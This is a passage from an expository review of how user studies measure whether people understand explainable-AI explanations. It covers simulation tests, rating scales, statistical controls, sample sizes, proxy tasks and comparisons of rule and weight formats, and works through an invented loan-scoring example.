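This instrument seems to measure something that ordinary comprehension questions miss. Xuan and colleagues found that people who better understood the information in the explanations were not significantly better at recognising what the explanations left out. For counterfactual explanations, 53% of people judged the included information correctly and 39% recognised the missing information. Guessing at random among three options would give 33%.

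Some of the difference may come from how willing people are to answer "cannot infer". This answer was correct for every statement about missing information and for no others. A person who always chose it would score 100% on one half of the test and 0% on the other, so a tester needs both scores.

### Preferences and ratings

Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe a forced choice, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. Suppose the applicant with an income of 26,000 could receive either of these letters:

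- "Your total was 0 and you needed 1. Your time in the job added a point, and your debts took it away."
- "We refused your application because of your low income and your short employment history."

The letter about employment history is false, since the applicant's three years in the job added a point. Some people may still prefer it because it sounds like what a bank would write. Pinto and Paquette consider forced choice a rough measure of plausibility, not a true measure of intelligibility or faithfulness. Forced choice could help a lender decide between two letters it already knows to be accurate, if another test shows that people can use the one they prefer.

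People use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale to rate an explanation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" a system. They drafted nine statements, for example that the explanation seems complete, has enough detail or is useful to the person's goals. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement was essential for measuring satisfaction. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, so Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis without it.

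Answers to the different statements were highly consistent, tending to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha of 0.86). This shows that the statements measure much the same thing, but not that they measure understanding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) similarly found that across 30 scenarios, ratings of satisfaction, trust, completeness and most other qualities stayed close together. People may be reporting their general impression of an explanation, whichever quality they are asked to rate.

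Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of topics such as how cruise control works. The good versions averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The bad versions were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some incorrect statements, so the volunteers had several reasons to rate them lower. A false explanation that was fluent and detailed would be a harder test of the scale.

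Researchers nevertheless use ratings to measure understanding. Mohseni and colleagues cite six studies that did so with questionnaires, and only three in which people predicted a model's outputs. Designers can learn from ratings whether people feel lost, which they can't learn from an accuracy score. But people can feel that they have understood an explanation with no content, as in the diet app experiment.

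### Turning answers into a score

Suppose a person predicts the lender's decisions for 20 applicants before seeing any explanation and gets 12 right. They then read the explanation and get 16 out of 20 right on comparable cases. The simulation gain is

16/20 − 12/20 = 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

The 0.80 measures how well the person can now predict the model, while the 0.20 measures how much the explanation helped. Someone who knows a lot about lending might get 19 right without help, and could then gain at most 0.05 even from a perfect explanation. A negative gain would mean the explanation made the person's predictions worse.

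*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version of this for counterfactual questions put to a language model. The predictor sees a passage, a question about it, the model's answer, and a new question about the same passage. It guesses the model's answer to the new question, once without an explanation of the original answer and once with it. If *x* is the original input, *y* the model's answer, *x*′ the new input and *e* the explanation, then the two predictions are

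P(x, y, x′) and P(x, y, e, x′)

The two phases differ only in the explanation, *e*, so any improvement should come from it. In the loan example, volunteers would first learn that the lender had refused the applicant with debts of 12,000. They would predict the decision for debts of 9,000, then read the explanation and predict the decision again. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also used a two-phase design, with both people and language models as predictors.

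A tester also has to rule out guessing. If a person flips a coin for each of 20 two-way questions, the probability of getting at least 15 right is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.02

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. The probability of getting at least 14 right by guessing is about 0.06, just above the customary limit of 0.05, so a person needs 15 right answers before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. The probability of guessing 12 or more right is 0.25. With four options per question, nine right answers are enough, because the probability of guessing at least that many is 0.04.

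This calculation assumes that people guess "approve" and "refuse" equally often. If the tester drew 20 applicants at random from the 16 kinds, someone who always answered "refuse" would get almost 14 right on average. With ten approvals and ten refusals, the same person would get ten right.

Ruling out guessing is also much easier than showing that a person understands the whole table. Suppose the tester spreads the ten approvals evenly over the five kinds of approved applicant. The person who looks only at income and missed payments would get two wrong and score 18 out of 20. To catch this mistake, the tester has to look at which answers were wrong. One person could gain four answers by luck, so researchers usually average over many people.

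### The student-behaviour questionnaire

Pinto and Paquette designed a questionnaire with both forward and counterfactual simulation to test explanations of their model of students who game the system. The model's input is a "clip" of five consecutive actions in the algebra software, such as entering an answer or asking for a hint. Participants see each clip as a grid with a row for each of the 24 features and a column for each of the five actions. A blue cell means the feature was present. The model's learned patterns appear as green grids with the same 24 rows but only three columns. The rows have codes from v01 to v24 instead of names.

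A pattern matches a clip if every marked cell in the pattern appears, in the same arrangement, somewhere in the clip, even if the clip has extra blue cells. Suppose a pattern has v07 in its first column, v19 in its second and v11 in its third. If a clip has v07 at action 3, v19 at action 4 and v11 at action 5, the pattern matches and the model labels the clip as gaming.

In the forward simulation, participants say whether the model would label a clip as gaming and, if so, which pattern matches. Asking for the pattern is a good precaution, because a person who guessed "gaming" often can't name the pattern. In the counterfactual simulation, participants see the model's label and choose the one change that would alter it. For the invented clip, "remove v19 at action 4" would be correct if no other pattern matches. Participants also rate their confidence in each answer.

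The full model would be laborious to simulate by hand. The version that Pinto and Paquette published in 2025 has 132 patterns, and each could match at actions 1 to 3, 2 to 4 or 3 to 5. To be sure that a clip is *not* gaming, a person would have to make at least 396 comparisons.

Knowledge of students might not help much either. An expert had labelled the clips, and among clips the model had not seen in training, the expert considered only 32% of those it flagged to be gaming. The model also missed 58% of the clips that the expert considered gaming. A teacher who answered from experience would therefore often fail to predict the model's answers. The model flags only about 8% of clips, so a test with randomly selected clips would reward people who always answered "not gaming".

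Pinto and Paquette treat the average accuracy as a measure of both intelligibility and faithfulness. Faithfulness is hardly in doubt here, because the patterns contain everything the model has learned. But accurate predictions don't establish faithfulness in general, as the misleading explanations of the bail model showed.

The test may also be a poor measure of intelligibility. Someone can answer every question correctly by finding one arrangement of coloured cells inside another, without knowing that the columns are a student's actions or that the software teaches algebra. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues more generally that a person can replicate a transparent process without understanding what lies behind it. It refers to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

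People would have much more to understand if they saw the names of the features instead of codes. In one pattern from a human expert, a student asks for help while searching for the last hint, enters a wrong answer, and then enters a similar wrong answer. A teacher can recognise this as fishing for the solution, or object that a student who is stuck might do the same. The teacher could not make either judgement from codes.

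The codes also prevent the questionnaire from testing plausibility, as Pinto and Paquette concede. If participants did well, it could mean either that people can understand an explanation without finding it plausible, or that doing well on this test does not amount to understanding. If they did badly, the number of cells might be the cause.

In 2025, Pinto and Paquette still planned to run both kinds of simulation, and they don't appear to have published any results since.

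A tester could test the role of plausibility by adapting the comparison between the original and swapped loan scores. Participants would read either true descriptions of the patterns or versions with the features swapped, and then predict from memory the labels that follow from what they had read. If people can understand only plausible explanations, participants who read the swapped versions should do no better than people who read no description. Adding the real names to the grids would not be enough, because participants could ignore the names and go on comparing cells.

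## What makes the result of such a test believable?

Volunteers who read an explanation of a model and then correctly predict 90% of its outputs may have understood the explanation. But they may also know the subject well enough to manage without it, or the explanation may have contained the answers. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed an experiment to rule out these alternatives, and found clear evidence in only two cases that explanations helped.

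### Closing the loopholes

An explanation can give away the answer. The invented letter that begins "Your total was 0 and you needed 1" reveals that the lender refused the loan, so a volunteer who reads it and then predicts a refusal hasn't shown any understanding of the model. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that explained cases to people and tested them on the same cases. In their own forward test, people see explanations of some cases and predict the model's output for others. In their counterfactual test, people see an explanation of the original case and predict the output for an altered version of it.

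Another solution is to use explanations that don't reveal the output by themselves. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people a curve with one stretch highlighted and asked whether a simulated AI would label the curve A or B. The label depended on whether that stretch contained a peak or a valley, so people had to examine the curve as well as the highlighting.

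People can also learn from examples alone. Someone who sees 16 applicants and the lender's decisions may notice that missed payments matter before reading any explanation. A fair baseline is therefore the score of people who saw the same examples without explanations. Hase and Bansal were the first to include such a baseline. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, Rong, Leemann and colleagues warn against comparing explanations only with each other, because one will always come out best even if none helps. Suh and colleagues found even weaker baselines in some papers, which compared a new explanation with one that had grammatical errors or flawed logic.

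If people can skip questions, an explanation that covers few cases may look better than it is. For example, the explanation "The lender refuses anyone with a missed payment" determines the answer for only eight of the 16 kinds of applicant. A volunteer who answers only those eight gets 100%. A volunteer who has to answer all 16, and guesses the other eight by flipping a coin, averages 12 right, or 75%. Hase and Bansal therefore required a prediction for every input.

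Their last control deals with people who already know the subject. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A person who ignores the explanation and predicts the true answer every time will predict the model with 90% accuracy, having learned nothing about it. If the tester instead picks 50 questions that the model gets right and 50 that it gets wrong, the same person scores 50%, no better than guessing.

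More generally, if the model is right on a share *a* of the questions and the person knows the true answer to a share *k*, a person who always gives what they think is the true answer scores

a·k + (1 − a)(1 − k)

When *a* is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for any *k*. The control mattered in Hase and Bansal's experiment because their two main models were right 81% and 83% of the time.

The formula assumes that the person is equally good at the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong, but people and models often find the same cases hard. Someone who knows the truth in 90% of the cases the model gets right, and in 60% of those it gets wrong, scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% on a balanced test. A balanced test therefore still needs a baseline. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where they used language models in place of human readers.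 On balanced inputs, a language model that knew only the task and the names of the categories sometimes scored above 70%. To do so, it must have given the same wrong answer as the model it was predicting in at least 40% of the cases that model got wrong.

Balancing also makes the score a poor estimate of how often people would predict the model correctly in normal use. A person who predicts 80% of the model's correct outputs and 40% of its mistakes scores 60% on a balanced test. If the model is right 90% of the time in normal use, the same person would predict 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76% of its outputs.

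### What was left after the controls

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates, ten of whom returned for a second test with different materials. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. There were five kinds of explanation:

- LIME, the common method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case, showed the weights of five features.
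- Anchor gave a rule under which the output would very probably stay the same.
- Prototype showed the most similar known case and the features that mattered most to the match.
- Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
- Composite combined the other four.

In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them. Before seeing explanations, people predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations, with the 95% margin of error. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last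 two combine reviews and incomes.

| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
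| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, and even these are not very secure. The table contains 20 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so we would expect one "significant" result even if no explanation helped anyone. The baseline also came from the same people in an earlier round, who might have improved simply by answering the same questions twice. The forward test shows little sign of this, since three of the five groups did slightly worse the second time. But all five groups improved in the counterfactual test, so practice could account for part of the Prototype result. A separate group that answered twice without any explanation would have shown how much people improve from practice alone.

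The forward test may also have underestimated how much the explanations helped. People could not look back at the examples while making predictions, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

One of the film reviews shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output. The model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and people had to predict its output after several words were changed, including "bittersweet", which became "teary". Anchor's rule was that the output would probably stay positive as long as "bittersweet" was present. This didn't help, because the new sentence no longer contained the word. Across all the explanations, only seven of 13 answers to this question were correct.

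People also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings for both incomes and reviews, yet Composite improved predictions about incomes by only 0.3 points. For reviews, the data were compatible with anything from a 2.9-point drop to a 5.2-point rise in accuracy when a rating rose from 4 to 5. Hase and Bansal note that these results do not prove ratings and accuracy are unrelated, but they give no reason to use one in place of the other.

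### Who takes the test

Hase and Bansal accepted only students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations relied on ideas such as conditional probability. They also excluded two people who did badly on a screening test of whether they understood their explanation method. This screening makes sense for comparing methods among capable readers, but in a study of whether non-experts understand an explanation, it would remove the people who don't. Such a study should screen people only on whether they understand the instructions.

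Rong and colleagues recommend recruiting people with the same background as the eventual users. Crowdsourcing sites supply many participants quickly, but some may be programmers. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 papers with user studies. Of the 152 that tested only lay users, 107 contained no sign that participants were asked about their technical background.

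Peters and Carman also judged that 68% of the 220 papers generalised beyond the people they had studied. They applied a strict criterion, counting any paper with even one present-tense sentence such as "people prefer" one kind of explanation. Researchers still seem to record participants' technical background rarely. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that 34 reported what participants knew about AI.

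*Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of explanations for credit limits, reported that 71% of its participants had less than moderate familiarity with AI and 81% had less than moderate familiarity with how people apply for a credit limit. Readers can use such figures to judge how closely the participants resemble real applicants.

Online participants may also click through a survey without reading it, so researchers include attention checks. *Explanation Navigator* lost only four of 320 participants this way. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) used three checks, such as whether 6 + 19 equals 15, and 53 participants (41%) failed at least one, though one of the checks may have had a wrong answer key. Leaving these participants out hardly changed the results. The researchers had announced before the study that their main analysis would include everyone, so they couldn't choose whichever analysis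 gave the better result.

A comprehension check tests whether people know what they are supposed to do. Baer and colleagues gave theirs before assigning people to groups, and turned away anyone who failed twice. The timing matters because if people drop out after seeing a difficult explanation, those who remain in that group may be unusually able or patient, which would make the explanation seem easier than it is.

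When each person sees several explanations, the order matters too. People get better with practice and then get tired. Rong and colleagues describe a study in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first used its explanations less than people who saw its strengths first. The usual remedy is to vary the order. With three explanations, one third of the participants could see them in the order ABC, one third BCA and one third CAB, so that each explanation comes first, second and third equally often. About 55% of the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed avoided the problem by showing each person only one version. This requires more participants, because differences between people add to the noise.

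Free-text answers need a different kind of check, since somebody has to decide whether "it goes by the big bump" counts as a correct statement of the rule. Baer and colleagues had two people independently sort 200 such answers into those that named the right pattern, the wrong pattern or no pattern. They agreed on 173, or 86.5%. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, because most answers fell into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

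κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was 0.745, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 47% agreement. The coders then discussed the 27 answers they had disagreed on until they settled on a category for each.

### How many people a test needs

A study with too few participants can easily miss a real difference. The number it needs depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect and how much people's scores vary. Baer and colleagues expected scores to lie anywhere between 35% and 95%, which gives a standard deviation of 0.173. They planned for 50 people in each group. The smallest difference between two groups that such a study can reliably detect is approximately

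(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.173 × √(2/50) = 0.086

or 8.6 percentage points. The 1.645 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false positive in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. The 0.842 comes from requiring 80% power, which means that if the true difference is 8.6 points, four in five such studies will detect it. Halving the detectable difference requires four times as many people. To detect a difference of 5 points, each group would need about 148.

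The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed standard deviation. In the two groups that saw the most accurate explanations, the actual standard deviations were 0.237 and 0.179. With these values, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10.3 points or more.

Few researchers seem to make this calculation. Peters and Carman found that 111 of 126 quantitative papers reported no power analysis. More recently, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study, and 21 purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. With two groups of eight and the same standard deviation of 0.173, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more, roughly twice the largest gain Hase and Bansal measured for any explanation.

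### When a test finds no difference

A non-significant result does not show that an explanation makes no difference. The Composite explanation changed people's predictions about incomes by 0.3 points, with a margin of error of 10.3, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 10 points to a gain of just over 10.

Researchers can use a non-inferiority test to support a claim that there is no important difference. They decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then check whether the data rule out a loss of that size. Baer and colleagues chose 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 questions. They combined this test with an ordinary test for a reduction, which gives four possible conclusions.

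| | The data rule out a loss of 10 points | The data do not rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary test finds a reduction | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
| The ordinary test finds no reduction | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

Two of their comparisons show why the second test is useful. People who saw slightly inaccurate highlighting scored 6.6 points lower than people who saw fully accurate highlighting (confidence interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 higher). In a comparison of two less accurate versions, the difference was 1.9 points (from 7.0 lower to 3.2 higher). The ordinary test found no significant reduction in either case, but only the second comparison is evidence that the difference is too small to matter.

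The label "meaningful reduction" is slightly too strong because it covers any detected loss that *might* be as large as 10 points. One loss with this label was 8.1 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 14.2.

### An average that describes nobody

Suppose half of the volunteers work out the loan score and get 95% of the questions right, while the other half never grasp it and get 50%. The average, 72.5%, wrongly suggests that everyone understood it moderately well. A designer who relies on the average might try to make the explanation a little clearer for everyone, when half of the readers need no help and the other half need something different.

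In Baer and colleagues' study, people shown the fully accurate highlighting scored 69% on average, but they tended to score either very well or close to 50%. Plotting each person's score reveals such a pattern. On a test of 20 questions with two possible answers each, the researchers could also report how many people got at least 15 right, the point at which guessing becomes an unlikely explanation.

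### Predicting the model and making decisions

A test can have all these controls and still measure the wrong thing. People asked to predict a model's outputs have to pay attention to its explanations, but a nurse or counsellor making a decision can glance at the output and ignore the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this difference matters. The paper calls predicting a model's outputs a **proxy task** because the task stands in for the real use of the system.

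Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations showed either photographs of four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no help.

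| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: people who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preferences and trust ratings reversed between the two tasks. In the real task, people preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, even though the lists left them more likely to follow the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists tiring to check and accepted the recommendation instead. In a separate study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them examine the explanations more carefully.

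The evidence is stronger for preferences than for accuracy. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either task, so the proxy task's result was correct on that point. It did not show the difference that appeared when the AI was wrong, but each person saw only three of the AI's mistakes per explanation. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results.

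In the real task, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% when they also saw explanations. The proxy task alone could not have shown that explanations helped, because everyone in it saw one.

Later studies have found similar discrepancies. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Kares and colleagues, which compared three ways of highlighting the important parts of an image. Which one came out best depended on whether they were judged by people's ratings, people's performance on proxy tasks or computed measures of the explanations. Results can also differ between proxy tasks. Rong and colleagues report that Arora and colleagues found differences when people had to alter an input to change the output, but not when they had to predict the output.

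In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations significantly improved people's performance, but people's ratings did not differ significantly between useful explanations, empty explanations and no explanation. A study that relied on ratings alone might have concluded that all three were equally good, although that conclusion would also require a non-inferiority test.

How much this matters depends on who reads the explanation. Like the people judging plates of food, a doctor who uses a model's advice has to decide whether to follow it, so a prediction test can't show whether an explanation will improve the doctor's decisions. A refused applicant doesn't have to make that choice, and has a strong reason to read the letter carefully. Answering questions about what the model would do with different data is close to the applicant's real task.

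### Screening explanations without people

A study with all these controls is expensive, so researchers can usually test only a few explanations. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a cheaper first step called **SimEvals**. The researchers train a machine learning model (the "agent") on the information that participants would see. For a counterfactual test, for instance, each training example contains a case, the output of the model being explained, an explanation and the correct answer to the test question. The researchers then measure the agent's accuracy on new cases, and repeat this for each kind of explanation. If even a trained agent can't get the answer from an explanation, people probably can't either.

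They compared agents with people on two tasks, with 20 crowd workers for each kind of explanation. One task was to judge whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. The other was to detect whether a model's training data contained a systematic error, in which some people's real ages had been replaced by the average age. Besides LIME, the explanations included SHAP, another feature attribution method, and the scores from a GAM, a readable model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

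| Explanation | Effect of a change: agent | Effect of a change: people | Data error: agent | Data error: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents correctly identified which explanations would help people with each task. LIME was of little use for finding the data error but was best for predicting the effect of a change. SHAP is less suited to that prediction because a positive score means that a feature contributed to the output, not that increasing the feature would raise the output further.

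The agents were much less informative about how well people would do. With LIME, the agent predicted the effect of a change almost perfectly, while people averaged 69%. Chen and colleagues observed that many, but not all, of the crowd workers had learned to use the explanation. They warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people, and that an agent's accuracy measures only the information in an explanation, not the effects of people's biases or of how the explanation looks.

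They also compared agents with Hase and Bansal's participants, and LIME did better than Anchor with both. But the comparison is loose, because the agent received an explanation of the same case it had to predict and could have read the answer from LIME's weights. Hase and Bansal had prevented this. The human figures also appear to combine the forward and counterfactual tests, while the agent did only the forward one.

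The method has had one test with professional users, described in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which involved fraud analysts who review online purchases. An earlier study of the analysts had found no significant difference between three kinds of explanation, and a test with the agents found none either. This agreement is weak support for the method, because the earlier study had limited statistical power and could have missed a real difference. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) extends the idea by training "proxy humans" to find out which properties of an explanation matter for which task.

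Trained agents cannot be used to test whether plausibility affects understanding. An agent has no beliefs about lending, so it would learn the loan score with two labels swapped as easily as the original. Testing whether the swapped version is harder to understand requires human participants.

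## Do non-experts understand models that are called interpretable?

Many non-experts can work out what a small model will do while they can see it. They do worse when they have to remember the model or work backwards from a desired output. How well they do also depends on the type of model and how much of it they see. Seeing how a model works can also make them less likely to correct its mistakes.

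### Rules, trees and tables

The same rules can appear in several formats, such as a decision table, which has a row for each combination of conditions that matters. The invented loan score fits in a table with five rows.

| Missed payment | Income of at least 30,000 | Two years in the job | Debts over 10,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Any | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Any | Any | Approve |
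| No | No | Yes | No | Approve |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| No | No | No | Any | Refuse |

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, gave inexperienced users credit-scoring models in different formats. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that these users preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them.

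Larger models are harder for people to use, and Lage and colleagues tested which ways of making a model larger cause the most trouble. They wrote rules about the food that imaginary aliens like, or the medicines that suit them, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule was that the alien wanted dairy or vegetables if it was calm, or if it was grumpy and the weather was rainy. Participants had to say what the rules would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether that would change if one fact were different.

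The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer for each addition to the rules.

| Addition | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings. Extra lines and items had a significant effect in only one, and repetition had no significant effect in either.

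A concept here is a group of conditions that the rules use repeatedly. A lender could define a "settled applicant" as someone with at least two years in the job and debts of no more than 10,000. The loan score can then be written as one sentence: approve anyone without a missed payment who earns at least 30,000 or is a settled applicant. But Lage and colleagues' participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make an explanation harder to scan.

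None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so the participants probably took more time instead of making more mistakes. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer to a question about a changed fact were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for a plain prediction.

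These results come from people who could already use such rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, excluding nearly all the others for failing two sets of practice questions. They suspected many of those excluded were rushing to get paid, but some may have tried and failed to understand.

In these experiments, an explanation didn't have to agree with people's intuitions for them to understand it well enough to apply it. No one has intuitions about what a grumpy alien eats in the rain, yet the remaining participants could apply the rules accurately. However, the rules didn't contradict anything people believed, so they were an easier test than the loan score with two labels swapped.

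### Weights that people can see

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on linear models. Across four experiments, 3,800 people in the United States estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw the model's weights, while others saw a "black box" that showed only the inputs and the predicted price. For ordinary apartments, all versions predicted the same price after rounding, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the model was presented.

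The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. The others studied ten apartments with the model's predictions and the true prices. For each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw two weights predicted the model best. The test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other groups, a large difference. People in the black-box groups had studied the same examples, so the improvement came from seeing the formula. But people who saw all eight weights did worse than every other group, including people who saw no weights. A model with eight features is small by machine learning standards, and an engineer would readily call it interpretable.

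Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw two weights followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were. Those who saw the weights reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

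The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so the three bathrooms contributed $1,050,000 and the 726 square feet of floor area only $726,000. People who saw these weights could have worked out that the prediction was too high. Yet they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not see them. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and it grew to about 0.3 when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

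In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned that there would be a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a model predict $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between people who saw two weights and people who saw the eight-feature black box. People who saw the weights were also no longer worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

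Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that this happened because the weights distracted people from the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. To test this in their fourth experiment, they told some of 800 new participants in a red message that the combination was unusual. People who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who didn't, but the difference was not significant among those who got the message.

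Distraction by too much information is a reasonable explanation, but the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which doesn't contain much information. Perhaps people found the price convincing because they could see on the screen how it was calculated. A warning would help in that case too, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In the asthma case, by contrast, readable rules helped researchers find a dangerous flaw. The difference may come from what people were trying to do. The medical researchers were inspecting a model, while the participants were pricing apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the trick apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms. The visible weights helped them because they were looking for places where the model would fail.

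### Rules against weights

Earlier comparisons of rules and weights disagree about which format people understand better. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested both on 340 people recruited online. Participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines (high or low quality) and mushrooms (poisonous or edible) from six measurements of each. One group saw a small decision tree, another saw a weight for each measurement, and a third sometimes saw the tree and sometimes the weights. Everyone made 40 predictions, some with the explanation visible and some from memory, and then tried 40 times to alter the network's output by changing one measurement.

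| Test | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, forward, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine, forward, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wine, counterfactual | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Neither rules nor weights were better in every case. Rules worked well for mushrooms as long as people could see them, perhaps because the measurements relate to the output in less linear ways and the tree was slightly smaller. But people found the rules hard to remember. When they could no longer see the tree, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine, where guessing would give 50%. People who saw weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on the screen. On counterfactual questions, people did better with weights for wine, but the two formats did not differ significantly for mushrooms.

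The tree and the weights approximated the network, matching its output in 90% of the test cases. A person who applied them perfectly would therefore have scored 90% in the forward test, so a score of 78.7% looks fairly good.

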